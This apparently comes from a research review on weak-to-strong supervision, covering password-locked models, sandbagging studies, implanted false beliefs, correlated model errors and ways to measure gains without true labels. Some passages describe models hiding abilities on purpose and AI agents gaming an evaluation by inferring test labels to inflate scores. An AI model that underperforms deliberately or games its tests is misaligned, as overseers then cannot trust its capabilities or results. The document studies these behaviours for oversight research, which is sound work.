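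One study of hidden abilities includes a true weak-to-strong test. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password lets the experimenters measure exactly how much ability is hidden. They then fine-tuned the locked models, without the password, on answers from Llama 7B. The fine-tuned models became more accurate than Llama 7B but stayed below their scores with the password, often by a wide margin.

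Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that the students may have found Llama 7B's errors too hard to imitate fully. Surprisingly, training a student further on answers from the weak model it already imitated also raised accuracy slightly on two of four tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues did not measure misfit or vary the structure of the errors, so the experiment confirms a gain but does not test any particular explanation for it.

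Later studies use similar models to investigate sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) plants failures by copying real mistakes from a weaker model, and *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) uses 48 models whose abilities are hidden in four ways. These models could be useful starting points for weak-to-strong tests, but the studies address a different question.

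### An experiment that varies three conditions

An experiment with a planted ground truth could vary linear availability, error structure and training length separately. For example, an experimenter could invent many plants, half of them toxic. A plant is toxic if it grows by water or has red flowers, but not both. Leaves are a less reliable clue, because 70% of toxic plants have spotted leaves and 70% of non-toxic plants have plain ones.

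The experimenter continues pretraining two copies of a language model on descriptions of these plants. The first copy's texts also identify the toxic plants, which should make toxicity linearly available. The second copy's texts mention an unrelated property instead. The second copy can recognize habitat and flower colour, but no weighted sum of the two reveals toxicity. Probes trained on true labels would have to confirm that toxicity is linearly available only in the first copy.

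The weak supervisor is a small model whose training text did not cover toxicity. If the experimenter trains only its output layer on true labels, it can do no better than classify by the leaves, which gives patterned errors and 70% accuracy. For the random condition, the experimenter flips 30% of the true labels. The experimenter then trains only the output layer of each student, either briefly or until its fit stops improving, on far more labels than the student has features. The table shows what each theory predicts. "Gain" means an improvement in accuracy, except in the misfit column, where it means an improvement in squared loss.

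| Linearly available? | Errors | Training | Expansion | Misfit theorem | Availability alone is enough | Limited fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Random | Short | Gain | Does not apply | Gain | Gain |
| Yes | Random | Long | Gain | Gain equals misfit | Gain | Gain |
| Yes | Patterned | Short | No guarantee | Does not apply | Gain | Gain if toxicity is prominent |
| Yes | Patterned | Long | No guarantee | No gain | Gain | No gain |
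| No | Random | Short | No guarantee | Does not apply | No gain | No gain |
| No | Random | Long | No guarantee | No guarantee | No gain | No gain |
| No | Patterned | Short | No guarantee | Does not apply | No gain | No gain |
| No | Patterned | Long | No guarantee | No gain | No gain | No gain |

In the expansion column, paraphrases count as neighbours. A wrongly labelled description has many correctly labelled paraphrases when errors are random, but none when errors are patterned, because every paraphrase mentions the same leaves. The misfit theorem does not apply after short training because the student has not yet reached its best fit.

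The most informative comparison is between short and long training on patterned errors when toxicity is linearly available. If availability alone were enough, the student would stay accurate throughout training. Under the limited-fitting explanation, it should start out more accurate than its supervisor, then fall to 70% as it learns to judge by the leaves.

Whether the student's early predictions follow toxicity or the leaves depends on how prominent toxicity is in its features. Early in training, the student's reliance on a feature grows in proportion to the feature's variance times its correlation with the labels. The supervisor's labels have a correlation of 1 with the leaves and 0.4 with toxicity. The early predictions will therefore follow toxicity, the true property, only if the toxicity feature has more than 2.5 times the variance of the leaf feature. The experimenter could try to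 vary this ratio by changing how many texts mention each property.

The design also gives exact numbers for the misfit relation. Suppose toxic plants have the value 1 and the others −1. With random errors and long training, gain and misfit should both be 0.84 if toxicity is linearly available. If it is not, the student has to rely on the leaves. The misfit should then be 0.97 and the gain only 0.30, with accuracy still at 70%. (The loss falls at all only because the student's predictions are close to zero and so avoid large errors.)

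Repeating the experiment with full fine-tuning would test two theories that make different predictions. A fully fine-tuned student could work out the rule from habitat and flower colour, even if toxicity is not linearly available in the pretrained activations. In that case, with random errors, the expansion theory would predict a gain if the student fits the labels well and treats paraphrases alike. A theory that requires the concept to be linearly available from the start would predict no gain.

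The same method could separate elicitation from knowledge transfer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* had to infer the difference from reference models, and its similarity measure cannot detect knowledge that the student has but does not yet use. An experimenter could instead plant some facts only in the student and others only in the supervisor, then check which ones the trained student gets right.

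### Are planted concepts stored like natural ones?

The main objection to planted tests is that a language model may store a planted concept differently from one it learned in ordinary pretraining. The best evidence on this comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. Its most successful method fine-tuned the model on 40,000 varied, generated documents that treated a false fact as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

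Linear probes trained to separate true statements from false ones usually classified these implanted facts as true, except for the most absurd. But the probes also classified false facts as true when the researchers only stated them in the prompt, and models often abandoned those facts when challenged. So a planted concept that passes an ordinary probe may still differ from natural knowledge.

Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts, included 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 to classify the remaining one. The probes recognized most of the implanted falsehoods, including those that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity. They failed on all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended, and on three of five plausible events dated before that.

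A successful probe does not prove that the model stores planted knowledge differently. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and Slocum and colleagues think the probe may have detected this difference. The invented plants should resemble the plausible events, since nothing in the model's training data contradicts them. But the evidence concerns individual facts, and a rule that applies to thousands of new descriptions might behave differently.

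When a model learns to hide an ability can also affect how much data it needs to recover it. In a toy task with small networks, Greenblatt and colleagues compared models that learned to hide an ability from the start of training with models that learned to do so during later fine-tuning. Both groups recovered the ability, but the first needed two to four times as much data. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their planted abilities may be more prominent than natural ones, because the models had trained specifically on the task. Either effect could make weak labels look more effective in a planted test than they would be for a natural concept.

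Varied wording can make a concept harder to read from a model. When Mallen and colleagues used a mixture of question templates instead of one, the average PGR of their probes on Mistral 7B fell from 0.63 to 0.41. An experimenter who plants a concept with uniform texts may therefore make it unusually easy to find.

Running the same experiment on a natural concept, such as the sentiment of a review, would partly answer the objection. The experimenter would choose a concept that probes detect about as accurately as the planted toxicity rule, and could also plant that rule at several points in pretraining. If early planting, late planting and the natural concept all gave gains under the same conditions, differences in how the model stores concepts would matter little for these theories. If the gains were smaller when the model learned the concept earlier, planted tests would overstate what weak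 labels can bring out of an ordinary pretrained model.

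## What could be measured if the student were superhuman?

Experimenters so far have usually known the right answers, because the dataset contained them or the experimenters had planted them. If the student were superhuman, people could not supply true labels for its hardest tasks. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used true labels for scientific and evaluation purposes. Experimenters could still measure some of the quantities in the theories without such labels, but none of these alone would be enough to determine the gain.

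### Measurements with and without true labels

| Quantity | Needs true labels? | Why, or what links it to the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Yes | It compares both models with the truth |
| Strong ceiling and PGR | Yes | The ceiling model trains on true labels, and they also score it |
| Expansion | Yes | The experimenter has to separate rightly from wrongly labelled examples |
| Probe for linear availability | Yes | The probe trains on true labels |
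| Realizability | Yes | It concerns the student's best possible fit to the truth |
| Chance-corrected similarity | For the correction only | Different errors must lead to larger gains |
| Misfit | No | Realizability must hold |
| Disagreement | No | The student must be right on most disputed items |
| Comparison of representations | No | The ceiling model must be nearly perfect |
| Consistency across paraphrases | No | Expansion must hold |
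| Speed of fitting the weak labels | No | Slow fitting must mean that the student is learning the task |

Every label-free quantity in the table depends on an assumption that researchers can check only with true labels. Li and Cai's two situations differed only in the true answers, so no formula could calculate the gain from the visible quantities alone.

A more capable student may satisfy the theory's assumptions, but richer representations also let it represent more of its supervisor's errors. Charikar and colleagues expect the part of the truth that a student cannot represent to shrink as models become stronger. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests that a superhuman model trained on true labels would plausibly be almost perfect, in which case the student's distance from this ceiling model would nearly equal its true error. However, if a linear student can represent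 all of its supervisor's errors and trains fully, it has no misfit and no gain, however well it could have represented the truth.

Training curves have a similar problem. Rahman and colleagues could link slow fitting to better generalization only because they had true test scores. On a superhuman task, a slow rise in training reward could also mean that the student was gradually learning its supervisor's errors.

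Even preparing a standard experiment uses true labels, because the experimenters balance the classes. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* points out that real data may be very unbalanced, as when almost all available code is harmless. The confidence loss treats half of each batch as positive. If one script in a batch of 100 were malicious, the loss would push the student towards the wrong answer on at least 49 scripts.

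Checks that don't need labels are better at finding errors than at confirming that answers are correct. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether a student's answers are consistent. If exactly one of two statements is true and the student accepts both, it must be wrong about one of them. Contradictions on 10% of such pairs would mean that at least 5% of its answers are wrong. But a student that never contradicts itself could still be wrong very often. In Wen and colleagues' blog-post task, the annotators were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate.

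### Why current results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and supervising a superhuman model, and they expect both to make current results look too good.

Future models may imitate people much more easily than today's students imitate small models. Pretraining text contains a lot of human opinion and error, so a model may already have a prominent representation of what a person would say. The students in current experiments had no comparable reason to learn what a small language model would answer.

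This is mainly a problem for the limited-fitting explanation, which requires the student to learn the truth before its supervisor's errors. In the earlier example with a two-part prediction, the student learned the truth ten times as fast as the error and could reach a loss of about 0.02, compared with its supervisor's 0.25. If it learned both at the same speed, its lowest possible loss would be 0.20. If it learned the error ten times as fast as the truth, its loss would never fall below 0.25, so it could not improve on its supervisor no matter when training stopped.

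In *Three Concrete Challenges*, Canavan and colleagues ran a related test without a weak supervisor. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and said in the prompt that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. In other versions, they added punctuation to one solution or changed its tense. Accuracy fell most when the added feature was most prominent to the model. They include human beliefs among the features that might be more prominent than truth. In a real superhuman task, nobody would have the labels needed to notice that a method had found the wrong feature.

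The other difference is that today's tasks may already be in the pretraining data. The GPT-4 models had probably seen science questions much like those in the SciQ dataset. A superhuman model might instead acquire its knowledge through reinforcement learning, without reading demonstrations of it, and Burns and colleagues think such knowledge would be harder to bring out. If so, the knowledge may not be linearly available, and realizability may then fail for students with frozen features. Burns and colleagues also suspect that prior exposure helps prompting more than fine-tuning, so experiments that only prompt the student may be especially misleading.

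Burns and colleagues designed their image experiment partly to address this concern. The student had seen no class labels during pretraining, yet it beat its supervisor. But object categories are prominent in photographs, and a superhuman concept may not be as prominent in a language model's activations.

Wen and colleagues' method, which searches for labels that fit together according to the model, did no better than guessing in a test where the concept was not prominent. They gave Llama 70B pairs of poems and counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, without telling the model. Weak labels might have helped, because even inaccurate labels contain some information about which concept the supervisor has in mind.

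### More capable models make more similar mistakes

The gain may also depend on the supervisor and student making different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* compared the mistakes of 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after correcting for chance agreement. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

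*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found, in a larger sample, that more accurate models shared more errors than less accurate ones. This held even for models with different developers and architectures. On one leaderboard, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have given 13%, but that baseline is low because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

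If gains require different errors, this is discouraging for chains in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one. It implies less about human supervisors, because both studies compared models only with each other. Goel and colleagues also compared models of similar accuracy, while a superhuman student would be far more accurate than its supervisor and would have fewer errors to share. Researchers could study the human case directly by measuring how often people and models make the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

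Similar errors also make it harder to use agreement between models in place of true labels. Two models that are each right on 80% of two-class items, with independent errors, are both wrong on 4% of the items and agree on 68%. If they are both wrong on 12% instead, they agree on 84%. An experimenter who assumed independence would then infer an accuracy of 91% instead of 80%.

Using a single model as judge creates a different bias. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. If the judge were the running example's supervisor, which is right 70% of the time, a student that copied it perfectly would score 100%, and a student that always gave the true answer would score 70%. This scoring would reward the imitation that weak-to-strong training is supposed to avoid.

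### Human supervisors and expert labels

Researchers can study human supervisors today on tasks where experts know the answers. Burns and colleagues suggest having third-graders label data for the strongest available models. This resembles sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model and experts evaluate the result. If the findings were similar to those from small-model supervisors, the difference between human and model errors would be less of a concern.

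No published study appears to combine human supervisors, a current frontier model and independent true labels. Wen and colleagues came close in 2025, when they trained two reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet. One used human labels of the quality Anthropic used in production, and the other used labels that the pretrained model had generated for 5,000 pairs of responses. The assistants they then trained with each reward model scored about the same on average, but the one whose reward model used generated labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code.

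However, those scores came from another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, so they have the weaknesses of any model judge. Wen and colleagues also did not measure how accurate the human labels were, so the experiment cannot show a gain over the human supervisors. Their blog-post task had independent labels, because the bloggers had stated their own gender, but in that task the people supervised a Llama model.

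Expert labels can mislead too, especially if experts and non-experts share misconceptions. In the running example, the student corrects 11 of every 100 supervisor answers and spoils 5, for a gain of 6 points. Suppose the experts make the same mistake as the supervisor on 4 of the 11 corrected items. They would count 7 corrections and 9 spoiled answers, and report a loss of 2 points. If the experts instead erred at random on 10% of items, they would report an average gain of 4.8 points, which is too small but has the right sign.

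For some tasks, no expert knows the whole answer, but specialists can rule out parts of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgments to estimate accuracy. In its example, a cardiologist can say that a case involves no heart disease without knowing what the patient has. Suppose there are K possible answers and the experts rule out one of the wrong ones at random for each case. If the model chooses the answer they have ruled out in a share m of cases, then

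accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × m

With ten possible answers and m at 3%, the estimated accuracy is 73%. Scoring the supervisor in the same way would give an estimate of the gain without anyone knowing any of the full answers. However, in this example it takes about twelve times as many of these partial labels as ordinary ones to get the same precision.

The method also assumes that experts rule out every wrong answer equally often. If they mostly ruled out implausible answers, which a good model would rarely choose, the estimate would be too high. In the example, halving m to 1.5% would raise the estimated accuracy to 86.5%. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* tries to satisfy this assumption by choosing at random which specialist to ask about each case.

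### Outcomes that become known later

Forecasting provides true labels that nobody has at training time. An experimenter could train a student on human forecasts, wait for the events, and then score the student's forecasts and the humans'. If the questions concern events after pretraining ends, the answers cannot be in the pretraining data. Leakage is a practical problem with older questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) studied three models' forecasts on 568 questions and repeated its main analysis on the 414 that remained after a check for leaked answers.

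Forecasts would also work for testing the misfit relation. Many events are unpredictable, so even an ideal forecaster has some squared error, but this error is the same for supervisor and student and cancels when one's error is subtracted from the other's to get the gain. If an event has a probability of 0.7, a supervisor who says 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25 and a student that says 0.6 has 0.22. The difference of 0.03 equals the student's reduction in squared error measured against the true probability. About 40 independent questions like this one would be enough to put the measured gain two standard errors above zero.

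In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on people. This seems to support the trend towards similar mistakes, but some of the correlation comes from the events themselves. If an event had a 70% chance of happening, two ideal forecasters would both give 0.7 and have identical errors when it didn't happen. The comparison with people is also loose because the human figures come from different research. Asking people and models the same questions would make it fairer.

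### Answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is right. During 2026, AI systems proved results that had been open for decades, and a proof checker verified some of the proofs. Few people could have judged these proofs unaided, so similar problems could provide labels that are certain to be correct for tasks beyond most human supervisors.

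A weak-to-strong experiment could ask people to judge quickly whether mathematical statements are true, and train a frontier model on their answers. The test set should include false statements as well as true ones, and each false statement would need a checked proof of its negation, because failing to prove a statement doesn't show that it is false. The experimenter could then measure everything in the first table, including the ceiling, expansion and realizability, on statements that the supervisors often misjudge. People would still have to judge whether each formal statement matches its informal version, because a proof checker only confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement.

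The student must not be able to get the labels in some other way. In the study with automated researchers, Wen and colleagues found that their agents sorted programs by the model that had probably written them, because some models' programs were more often correct. The agents also discovered a few test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also worked on a separate test with different or harder problems, so that test did not expose them.

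### How far would the results carry over?

Wen and colleagues hope that solving weak-to-strong supervision on problems with measurable results will help with problems whose results can't be measured. But their methods did not always transfer, even from chat preferences to code.

Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case. Companies can train models directly on problems with checkable answers, which may make correctness more linearly available in mathematics than in judgments such as whether a plan is safe. The test problems are also limited to those that someone has proved or disproved, so they may be easier for models than unsolved ones. A gain in mathematics would therefore be good evidence that weak labels can bring out knowledge beyond the supervisor's, but poor evidence of how much they would bring out elsewhere. A failure would be more worrying, because there would then be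 less reason to expect success on less favourable tasks.

Researchers could test this kind of transfer before relying on it. They could measure how far the gain falls short of the misfit in mathematics, use that to predict the gain in programming, and then run the programs to check. They could then repeat this for forecasting, and later for medical cases that specialists eventually resolve. Each task would be harder to check mechanically than the last, but the prediction could still be proved wrong. If the relationship between gain and misfit changed a lot between these tasks, there would be little reason to trust it on a task without labels.

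Some questions may not have a true answer to predict. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political statements about what ought to happen. They wanted methods to be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics, but every existing method they tested did significantly worse on their difficult datasets than on ordinary ones. A student can disagree with its supervisor about values, and so have plenty of misfit, but nobody can measure a gain until people decide what should count as a right answer.
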